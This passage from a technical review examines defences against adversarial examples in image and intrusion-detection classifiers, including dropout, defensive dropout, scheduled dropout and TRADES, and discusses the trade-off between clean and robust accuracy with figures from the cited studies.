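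This benefit disappeared under stronger attacks on the MNIST networks. JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels one after another, had a success rate of 91.9% before training with dropout and 90.7% after. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces the chosen label, succeeded every time against a network trained with dropout. Dropout seems to have made the single FGSM step less effective without removing the nearby errors, so an FGSM test alone would have made it look like a useful defence.

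In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) compared nine training and defence methods, including plain training and dropout. They trained 16 networks per method and data set. They measured the average l2 change that a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack needed, rather than the error rate at a fixed perturbation size, so larger numbers mean more robustness. One of the data sets, Fashion-MNIST, contains greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

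| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 2.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Dropout | 1.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Dropout with added adversarial examples | 2.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Dropout lowered the required change on MNIST, raised it very slightly on Fashion-MNIST and left it the same on CIFAR-10. The dropout rate was 0.5 on MNIST but only 0.1 on the other two datasets, so their results are weak evidence about heavy dropout.

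Adversarial training can work better than it did in the last row. Ge and colleagues computed 10,000 adversarial examples on a finished dropout network and added them to the training set once, without updating them as the new network learned. Vivek and Babu computed new PGD examples throughout training for a CIFAR-10 network of the same type. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average l2 change of 0.88 to fool that network, compared with 0.12 for one with plain training.

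Ge and colleagues tested training methods against transfer attacks and found that plain and dropout networks were in general the most vulnerable. Dropout could in principle have helped, because it adds randomness to training, so two dropout networks might differ more than two plain ones and share fewer mistakes. The attacker in these tests knows the training method but not the resulting weights. The attacker trains eight substitute networks, looks for input changes that fool all eight, and keeps only those that also fool at least five of seven further networks.

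Random spiking, the new method in that study, replaces 20% of the first convolutional layer's outputs with random values during training. The values fall between the layer's smallest and largest outputs, so this method also disturbs units whose output is zero. It raised the required change to 0.32 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST, but not on MNIST, where it was 2.06. The two increases fit the idea that dropout's noise leaves too much undisturbed, although the experiment didn't separate the effect of disturbing inactive units from the effect of larger noise.

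### The intrusion-detection study

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested dropout on a very different kind of classifier. Their networks decide from features of network traffic whether a connection is harmless or part of an attack on a computer system. The researchers evaluated about 2,200 configurations, with one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features, three activation functions, and a dropout rate of either zero or 0.5. They attacked them with FGSM, PGD and BIM, which is a multi-step method like PGD but without the random start.

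The success rate was the share of perturbed inputs that changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Dropout made no clear difference to this rate at any network depth. The rate was slightly lower with dropout in the network with five hidden layers, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that dropout has no effect at all. The study's averages combine different perturbation sizes and feature counts, which strongly affect the success rate and widen the intervals. This variation could hide a small but consistent benefit, and comparing pairs of networks that differ only in dropout would be a more sensitive test. Still, dropout mattered much less than depth, the number of features or the activation function.

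elShehaby and Matrawy also claim that a simple network can beat adversarial training. At ε = 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against an ordinary network with one hidden layer, 30 features and rectified linear units. Against deeper networks with all the features, they succeeded more than half the time despite adversarial training. But the comparison changes the depth and the number of features along with the training method, and it includes no adversarially trained version of the small network.

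Some of the small network's apparent robustness may also come from gradient masking. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of rectified linear units to this masking, because these units pass back a gradient of zero when their input is negative. An attack that doesn't use gradients would show how much of the advantage is real. The perturbation sizes aren't comparable to those used on images, because the researchers scaled numerical features to a standard deviation of 1.

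### Two separate results in the layerwise study

*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and two co-authors, 2018) compared dropout with a form of adversarial training that perturbs the hidden layers instead of the pixels. At each of these layers, the method stores the gradient from the previous batch and adds a small step in the direction of that gradient's sign to the current batch, so training needs no extra backward pass. The network runs without perturbations at test time.

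They tested the method with and without dropout in a VGG network, a deep convolutional design. CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The accuracies are for clean images:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 92.1% | 69.8% |
| Dropout | 92.5% | 70.5% |
| Layerwise perturbation | 92.7% | 72.3% |
| Layerwise perturbation and dropout | 93.2% | 73.1% |

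The benefits of layerwise perturbation and dropout are roughly additive, which suggests that the two methods reduce overfitting in different ways. On CIFAR-100, layerwise perturbation improved clean accuracy by 2.5 points and dropout by 0.7.

A separate experiment measured accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10, using networks trained without dropout or data augmentation. The lack of augmentation partly explains the lower clean accuracies.

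| Training method | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | FGSM, ε = 0.06 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 89.4% | 67.5% | 41.2% | 34.7% |
| FGSM examples and clean images | 88.7% | 86.4% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| Layerwise perturbation | 91.2% | 88.0% | 79.1% | 68.4% |

Layerwise perturbation had the highest clean accuracy and a small lead at ε = 0.02, while training on FGSM examples gave higher accuracy at larger values of ε. Multi-step attacks might change this ranking, since both methods' advantages over plain SGD were measured with a single-step attack.

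Layerwise perturbation beats dropout on clean images in the first table and beats plain SGD under FGSM in the second. These results don't show that layerwise perturbation is more robust than dropout, because neither table includes results for dropout under attack.

### Dropout left on at test time

Wang and colleagues proposed "defensive dropout", which keeps dropout on at test time so that the network draws a new random mask for every prediction. An attacker may know all the weights and the dropout rate but can't know which units the next prediction will use. The researchers chose the highest test-time rate that kept the loss of clean accuracy within a set limit.

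On MNIST, they trained with a dropout rate of 0.3 and then varied the rate at test time. The success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell as follows:

| Dropout rate at test time | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 24.7% |
| 0.3 | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 13.9% |

The highest dropout rate lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, with dropout rates of 0.7 in training and at test time, the attack succeeded 43.3% of the time and clean accuracy was 77%, about three points below the best network. With stochastic activation pruning, another defence that randomly removes units, the attack succeeded 77.8% of the time at similar accuracy. The CIFAR-10 attack success rates are all multiples of 1/90, which would fit a test of ten images with nine target labels each. With so few attacks, the 43.3% could easily be off by ten points.

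The table suggests caution, because a test-time dropout rate of only 0.1 removed about three quarters of the successes. An attack that seeks the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary between two classes, where even a small disturbance of the network can reverse the result, but the attacker can respond by going further past the boundary. Ge and colleagues describe a defence by Cao and Gong, based on random noise in the image, that withstood low-confidence Carlini–Wagner examples but failed when the attacker raised the confidence slightly.

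The attacker can also remove much of the randomness from the gradient. The attack by Wang and colleagues computed each gradient from a randomly sampled sub-network, which gives a noisy estimate of the best direction. They found that the gradients varied more as the test-time dropout rate rose, and they considered this variation the main reason the defence worked.

Averaging the gradient over several dropout masks reduces this variation. Suppose 200 hidden units affect the gradient for one pixel, 105 of them by +1 and 95 by −1. Without dropout, the gradient is +10. When half of the units are randomly dropped and the rest are doubled, the mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 14. A single mask gives the wrong sign about 22% of the time. The average over 25 masks has a standard deviation of about 2.8 and the wrong sign about once in 5,000 times.

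This technique is called expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker samples many masks, averages their gradients, and moves the image in the direction that raises the average loss. The resulting perturbation works for most masks, including ones the attacker never sampled. With 25 masks, each step takes 25 times as much computation, which slows the attacker down but doesn't protect the network.

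Wang and colleagues report no attack of this kind. Their optimiser, Adam, smooths some of the noise by keeping a running average of recent gradients, but they ran it for only 100 steps for each setting of the attack. The 13.9% success rate therefore comes from an attack poorly suited to a random network. A suitable attack would probably succeed much more often, but no one has measured how much more for this defence.

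The study also compares defensive dropout with adversarial training, which it calls "totally vulnerable" to the Carlini–Wagner attack because the attack succeeds 100% of the time. But that attack has no fixed size limit, so it can succeed against almost any network by making larger changes, and its success rate alone doesn't show how large those changes were. Vivek and Babu recorded a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 for both plain and PGD training, although the PGD-trained network required a change about seven times as large.

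### Input dropout in single-step adversarial training

Dropout has a different role in adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that input dropout can limit the gradient masking that FGSM training often causes.

They trained the two MNIST networks described above on clean images and FGSM examples with ε = 0.3. To detect gradient masking, they used an attack that first takes a small random step and then a gradient step, with the total change still within ε. The random step moves the image away from the point where the loss surface curves most sharply. The table gives error rates:

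| Network after adversarial training | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | Most damaging FGSM transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without input dropout | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| With input dropout | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |

Under ordinary FGSM, the network without input dropout looks better. Adding the random step raises its error almost tenfold but hardly changes the error of the network with input dropout. Input dropout also halves the error under the most damaging transfer attack. Because that attack doesn't depend on the tested network's gradients, at least part of the improvement is real.

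Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the random masks produce more varied perturbations. Each time an image is reused in training, a different set of pixels is missing and the gradient points in a slightly different direction, so the network can't adapt to one fixed step. The masks only partly solved the problem. Before adversarial training, the loss after an FGSM step was 25% of the loss after a strong multi-step attack in the network with input dropout, and 23% in the network without it. Adversarial training reduced these figures to 8% and 1%.

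Dropout on hidden layers didn't have this effect. The network without input dropout still dropped half of the units in a later layer. Two other designs with hidden dropout had the same problem. The random step raised their errors from 2.2% to 14.8% and from 25.5% to 47.5%.

Adding input dropout to the other designs gave only marginal benefits. The researchers left it out of their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because Mishkin and colleagues had found that it significantly lowered accuracy there. Their main method, ensemble adversarial training, computes some perturbations on other, fixed networks to make the perturbations varied. For one MNIST design, this method lowered the highest error across twelve transfer attacks from 29.3% to 14.5%.

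Even the most favourable result for input dropout, an 11.1% error, shows only that the network resists FGSM with a random start, a single-step white-box attack. Multi-step PGD might cause many more errors.

### Dropout scheduling

Vivek and Babu tested single-step training with dropout against multi-step attacks. They first tracked the ratio of the loss on FGSM examples to the loss on the corresponding clean images. The ratio is above 1 when the attack works. On MNIST, it rose at first and then dropped quickly. It was below 1 after about 2,000 training steps, so from then on FGSM was making the images easier to classify.

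At about the same time, the loss began to rise on a fixed set of FGSM images they had computed on a separate network. They concluded that the network they were training was overfitting to its own single-step examples, so they tried dropout.

Dropout after the fully connected layer made little difference, but dropout after every non-linear layer, including the convolutional ones, greatly improved accuracy under PGD. A rate of 0.4 worked best. Higher rates reduced accuracy on both clean and perturbed images because the network could no longer fit the data.

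Finding the right rate for each network is difficult, so they replaced the fixed rate with a schedule. The rate starts high and falls in a straight line to zero:

rate = max(0, P · (1 − t/(rT)))

Here P is the starting rate, t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and r is the share of training during which dropout stays on. On CIFAR-10, P and r were both 0.5, so the rate was 0.25 after a quarter of the training and zero from the halfway point. On MNIST, the network was less robust when dropout ended before the halfway point. Vivek and Babu explain that the learning rate is high early in training, when the network can easily overfit to single-step examples.

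They compared the method with plain training, ordinary FGSM training and two multi-step methods. PGD used 40 steps with a perturbation size of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, and seven steps with a size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | Seconds per epoch, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 104 |
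| FGSM examples | 0.2% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 159 |
| FGSM examples with scheduled dropout | 88.5% | 69.5% | 45.7% | 82.0% | 187 |
| PGD examples | 92.1% | 75.2% | 47.2% | 85.7% | 820 |
| TRADES | 95.1% | 78.0% | 50.0% | 87.2% | 1,558 |

On CIFAR-10, scheduled dropout raised the accuracy of single-step training under PGD attack from 0.1% to 45.7%. This was 1.6 points below the accuracy of PGD training, a gap close to the variation between the three runs with scheduled dropout. Training took less than a quarter as long as PGD training, but clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower. The gap in robust accuracy was larger on the other data sets, at 3.6 points on MNIST and 5.7 on Fashion-MNIST.

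Besides differing in dropout, the two single-step methods in the table used different training images: ordinary FGSM training mixed clean images into each batch, while the new method used only perturbed ones. That difference probably doesn't explain the new method's higher accuracy under PGD, because Mądry and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples without dropout and got 0.0%. Mixing in clean images may account for some of the 12-point difference in clean accuracy.

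Several checks support the claim of real robustness. Accuracy under PGD fell slightly as the number of steps increased, then levelled off, and it reached zero at large perturbation sizes. White-box attacks did more damage than transfer attacks, as expected. CIFAR-10 networks of the same type trained with ensemble adversarial training had only 5.3% to 19.2% accuracy under the same PGD attack. But all the white-box attacks relied on gradients, so the true robust accuracy could be lower than 45.7%.

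### Dropout with multi-step adversarial training

None of these experiments compares multi-step adversarial training with and without dropout, so they don't show whether dropout improves robust accuracy there, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Dropout helped single-step training by keeping the attack effective, which PGD training already does without it. When Vivek and Babu trained on multi-step examples from MNIST, the ratio of loss on perturbed images to loss on clean ones rose and then levelled off, and they saw no overfitting for dropout to correct. Dropout could even do harm, because robust networks need more capacity than ordinary ones and dropout reduces the number of units available at each training step.

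A benefit from dropout is more plausible on CIFAR-10, because multi-step adversarial training does overfit there. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), the error under ten-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut to 51.4% at the end of training. Dropout, which is designed to reduce overfitting, might recover some of those 8.2 points. Stopping early recovers them without extra training, so dropout would have to improve on a PGD-trained network from the best point in its training, not just on the one from the final epoch.

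## Why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and when it raises it

Adversarial training raised clean accuracy in several of the MNIST experiments of 2014 and 2015, but it lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 13 points when Mądry and colleagues used PGD on CIFAR-10. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, offers an explanation for both results. Many patterns in an image are each slightly related to its class. Together they make a plain network very accurate, but a small perturbation can reverse all of them at once, so a robust network has to ignore them. When training images are scarce, a network can't learn these patterns reliably and loses little by ignoring them.

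### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose that d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√d = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the class 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone when p = 0.95.

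An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can shift the expected value of the weak features' average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The accuracy of predictions based on that average then falls from 99.87% to 0.13%, which the paper rounds to more than 99% and less than 1%. The attacker cannot reverse the sign of the strong feature, because that would require a change of more than 1.

A theorem in the paper shows that no other classifier avoids the problem. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against perturbations of size 2η or more is at most

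δ · p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with a clean error of 1% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with a clean error of 4% has at most 76%. Tsipras and colleagues give the same figures. At a clean error of 5%, the limit is 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves.

Counting inputs shows where the factor comes from. Among 10,000 clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong in 500, while the weak features still point to the right class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 100 of these 500 conflicts, or 20%. The attack makes the weak features look as if they came from the other class, which creates 9,500 conflicts in which the strong feature is right. These look just like the clean conflicts, so the classifier follows the strong feature in at most 20% of them, which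 gives at most 1,900 correct answers, or 19% of all attacked inputs. In the other 500 attacked inputs, every feature points to the wrong class, and each correct answer would come with 19 errors on clean inputs.

The most accurate classifier possible for this task weighs all the features together. It is right on about 99.95% of clean inputs and 0.6% of attacked ones, and the theorem limits the second figure to 1.0%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution of the inputs.

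Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training finds the robust solution in this model when the classifier is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises inputs on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, plain training gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Training on the worst-case loss makes both accuracies equal to p. The difference comes from the penalty ε‖w‖₁, which also appeared in the logistic regression on threes and sevens. A weight w on a weak feature adds ηw to the average score for the correct class, but the attack subtracts 2ηw, so the best weight is zero.

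### Weak features in real images

To look for the same effect in real data, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens on MNIST, with an l-infinity perturbation size of 0.2:

| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Attacked, training images | Attacked, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.38% | 92.10% | 13.69% | 14.95% |
| Adversarial | 94.05% | 70.05% | 76.05% | 74.65% |

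The last row must contain a mistake. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy on attacked test images can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images. The clean accuracy of 70.05% is more doubtful than the 74.65% under attack, since a drop of 24 points between training and test images would be surprising for a linear classifier with 785 parameters. If the 74.65% is right, adversarial training lowered clean test accuracy by at most 17.5 points. It lowered clean accuracy on the training images by 4.3 points.

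Tsipras and colleagues provide better evidence in a related experiment. Their plain classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while their adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used plain training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. With few pixels, plain training even produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Because they used plain training each time they added pixels, the choice of pixels must have caused the change in accuracy.

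Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, looked for such features in photographs by repeating an experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image with PGD until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and labeled the image as that class. Although most of these labels look wrong to a person, a new network trained on them classified 62.0% of the unperturbed test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real members of each class. When the researchers designed the perturbations to leave other networks unaffected, the accuracy was 11.3%, close to guessing.

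Some adversarial examples don't depend on such patterns. Crawford and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fooled one plain network also changed the outputs of four others trained from different random starts. About 64% of the successful perturbations barely affected the other networks at 1/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The explanation based on weak features therefore covers nearly all the successful attacks at the usual size of 8/255, but only about a third at 1/255.

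The remaining errors may be avoidable without a loss of clean accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to withstand small worst-case changes to its weights. It raised accuracy under perturbations of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, and earlier work found that it did not lower clean accuracy. But at 5/255, accuracy was 0.7%, the same as with plain training.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features adversarial training discards, using small models that compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Thirty of the features could reach a value of 6, and the other 70 could reach only 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features in every setting, including two in which plain training kept all 100. The perturbations had an l2 length of roughly 1, five times the largest value of a weak feature, so they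 could overwrite any weak feature. This matches the model of Tsipras and colleagues, and it shows that adversarial training can discard features in this way. However, Elimadi decided in advance which features would be weak, and the models did not classify anything, so the experiment does not show that the same thing happens in image classifiers.

### Clean accuracy by perturbation size

Tsipras and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on the full data sets, using PGD examples with several perturbation sizes. Their plain networks had clean accuracies of 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10. The table gives results for l-infinity perturbations, with robust accuracy measured at the perturbation size used in training. "Mixed" training used half clean and half perturbed images.

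| Data set and ε | Clean, adversarial | Clean, mixed | Robust, plain | Robust, adversarial | Robust, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.36% | 99.43% | 29.45% | 95.05% | 95.29% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.99% | 99.22% | 0.05% | 92.86% | 90.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.37% | 99.17% | 0.00% | 89.92% | 89.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 0.99% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 0.08% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
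| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 0.00% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points at a perturbation size of 2/255 and by 12.6 points at 8/255. Mixing in clean images at 8/255 recovered 5.2 of those 12.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. On MNIST at 0.3, mixed training had nearly the clean accuracy of plain training and almost the same robust accuracy as full adversarial training.

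Clean accuracy rose only on MNIST, at the smaller perturbation sizes. At a size of 0.1, adversarial training classified 5 more of the 10,000 clean images correctly and mixed training 12 more, gains small enough to be chance. An l2 size of 0.5 gave a similar gain of 10 images.

### Why small training sets favour adversarial training

Tsipras and colleagues found that, compared with plain training, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it when there were more. The increase was clearest on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10 and on a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes.

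The artificial task shows how this can happen. Suppose a plain classifier weights each feature by its average agreement with the label in the training data. In n training examples, this average has a random error of about 1/√n for each weak feature. With 100 examples the error is 0.1, more than three times the true value of 0.03, so most of what the classifier learns about the weak features is noise. For d = 10,000 and p = 0.95, its expected clean accuracy is:

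| Training examples | Weighting all the features | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 95% |
| 400 | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 95% |

Dropping the weak features raises clean accuracy when there are fewer than about 400 training examples and lowers it when there are more. Adversarial training on a small sample only approximates the right-hand column, because some weak features will correlate with the label by chance strongly enough to keep their weight. Scarce data can also lower robust accuracy, so a gain in clean accuracy doesn't mean the training set is large enough.

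This could explain the gains in the early MNIST studies. Goodfellow and Nøkland used networks that ignored the layout of the pixels. Such networks have to learn from examples what a convolutional network has built in, so even 60,000 digits may be few for them. The adversarial training was also relatively mild, since Nøkland used a perturbation size of only 0.08 and Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight to clean images.

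But nobody has confirmed the explanation for those networks. Neither study varied the number of training images, and Tsipras and colleagues used a convolutional network, in which adversarial training on all of MNIST hardly raised clean accuracy at any size. There are also competing explanations. The stopping rules in the maxout experiment may have differed, and Nøkland took several baselines from other papers. Training the maxout network on subsets of MNIST, with and without FGSM examples, would show whether its gain shrinks with more data.

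### TRADES, a loss with an explicit balance

Mixing clean and perturbed images is a crude way to balance the two accuracies. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived the TRADES loss by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For the wide CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, the boundary error measured with the 20-step attack was 41.5% after PGD training and 91.7% after plain SGD training.

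Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two parts with points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels, so an ε of 0.1 gives ten stripes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%.

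For two classes, with y = +1 or −1 and f(x) as the network's score, TRADES minimises the average of

φ(y·f(x)) + max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ), with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x

Here φ(a) is a loss that decreases as a grows, such as log₂(1 + e^(−a)). The first term is smaller when the model classifies the clean image correctly. The second term, which doesn't use the label, is large when the scores for the clean and perturbed images have opposite signs, and λ controls how much this disagreement affects the loss.

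In the earlier linear example, the attack lowered an image's score from 2 to −1.92. For that image, the first term is 0.18, and the second is 5.57 when λ = 1 and 1.53 when λ = 6. As λ grows further, the second term approaches 1 for every network, so it no longer affects training. On the striped line, training then tends toward the classifier that labels every stripe correctly, while a λ close to zero leads to the classifier that assigns the same label everywhere.

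When a network misclassifies a clean image, PGD training trains it to give perturbed versions the true label, while the second term of TRADES only trains it to give them the same output as the clean image. In *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES were less accurate on clean images but more accurate under AutoAttack than those trained with PGD. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had 79.7% clean accuracy and 47.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for PGD training. In a wider network, clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower with TRADES than with PGD training, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.9 points higher.

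### Whether the trade-off is inherent

On the striped line, no classifier can be both accurate and robust, because the correct label changes within ε of every point. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images are different. They measured the smallest l-infinity distance between images of different classes:

| Data set | Between test and training images | Between training images | Usual ε |
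|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

They left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the last two data sets. In every case, the distance is more than twice the usual ε, so perturbing two images of different classes by up to ε each can't make them identical.

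Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists when classes are separated in this way. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. A CIFAR-10 training image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. After a perturbation of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so the classifier still picks the same class. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

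The classifier in this proof needs to know every possible member of each class, including images that nobody has collected, and the distances between collected images are weak evidence about those. A sample from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 60,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, every pair of inputs from opposite classes almost certainly differs by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is over 60 times the perturbation of 0.06, a wider margin than any in the table, yet the theorem still rules out high clean and robust accuracy together.

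The separation is misleading here because the weak features vary so much that individual inputs are far apart, even though a small shift turns the distribution of one class's weak features into that of the other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, and that drawing a conclusion about the whole distribution requires assuming the samples represent it. Their results therefore show that the usual perturbations don't make the benchmark images themselves ambiguous, but not whether a network can learn a rule that is accurate and robust on new images.

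Human vision also suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people recognise objects accurately despite small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Even if a suitable classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate one, but argues that learning a robust classifier can still require more data.

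A shortage of data could produce a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that a large enough training set would remove. Tsipras and colleagues mention a model by Schmidt and colleagues in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, but a classifier trained on enough data can be both accurate and robust. If this were the whole explanation for real images, the loss of clean accuracy should eventually shrink as the training set grows. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, the loss appeared as the training set grew and remained when they used all the images. This is evidence against the explanation, but only for training sets up to that size.

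Robust self-training is meant to get around the shortage. In the version from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), a plain network first labels extra, unlabeled images. A second network then trains on the original and extra images with a TRADES-like loss. For the extra images, this loss rewards agreement with the plain network on both the clean and the perturbed version.

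Yang and colleagues found that networks trained with PGD, TRADES and robust self-training were all much less accurate on test images than on training images. Adding dropout to TRADES and robust self-training narrowed these gaps and raised both clean and robust accuracy. The other dropout experiments had left open what dropout adds to multi-step adversarial training, and this result suggests that it can help. Because both accuracies rose together, the original networks had not reached any inherent limit, though the result doesn't show how far the accuracies could rise before a limit applied.

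### Hard examples and methods that claim to reconcile the two accuracies

One reason for the gap between training and test accuracy may be that networks memorise unusual images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then trained with PGD examples on different parts of the data:

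| Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.6. These images seem to contain patterns that help classify clean images but fail under attack. A comparison of networks trained on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images supports this. A plain network reached 77.6% clean accuracy when trained on the hardest images and 78.5% when trained on the easiest. With PGD training, the hardest images gave 19.9% clean and 8.7% robust accuracy, while the easiest gave 61.6% and 39.6%.

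Adversarial perturbations also raise the probability of the wrong class more for hard images than for easy ones. If two images have scores of 1 and 5 on the correct side of a logistic classifier, and an attack lowers each score by 0.5, the probability of the wrong class rises from 0.27 to 0.38 for the first image but only from 0.007 to 0.011 for the second. This probability determines how strongly an image changes the weights during training, so the attack increases the hard image's influence more.

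Lee and colleagues found that, after the learning rate fell, networks trained with larger perturbations fitted more of the hard images and lost more test accuracy. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images had up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while a network trained without them had 0%. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the images, since a network usually gets the hardest images wrong if it hasn't trained on them. Still, the result shows that a network can fit perturbed training images without learning anything that helps it resist attacks on similar new ones. High robust accuracy on training data is therefore weak evidence that the trade-off can be avoided.

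Other researchers keep difficult images but change how the network trains on them. Wang and colleagues, who ran the comparison of TRADES with PGD training, studied images that a network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of only 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Reducing the training perturbation for these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 raised clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy. Reducing it for the remaining images made the network much less robust.

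The RAAT method combines this smaller perturbation with a second change. It makes two altered versions of each image, by cropping or similar operations, and attacks both. It then trains the network to make its output for a blend of the two attacked images match the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked versions.

A ResNet-18 trained with RAAT on CIFAR-10 reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than with PGD training. In the wider network, the gains were 0.05 and 0.8 points. On CIFAR-100, the wider network's clean accuracy was about the same as with PGD training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.5 points higher. These are averages over three runs, and the smallest differences are within the variation between runs.

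Wang and colleagues did not include a plain network, so their tables don't show how much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training RAAT recovers, though it is probably a small part. Crawford and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 94.1% for a plain CIFAR-10 network and 87.8% for an adversarially trained one of the same type, a gap of 6.3 points. The trade-off also appears between versions of RAAT. In the wider network, a variant with a different loss function raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.8% to 52.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points, to 82.8%.

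## Experiments in which adversarial training loses its advantage

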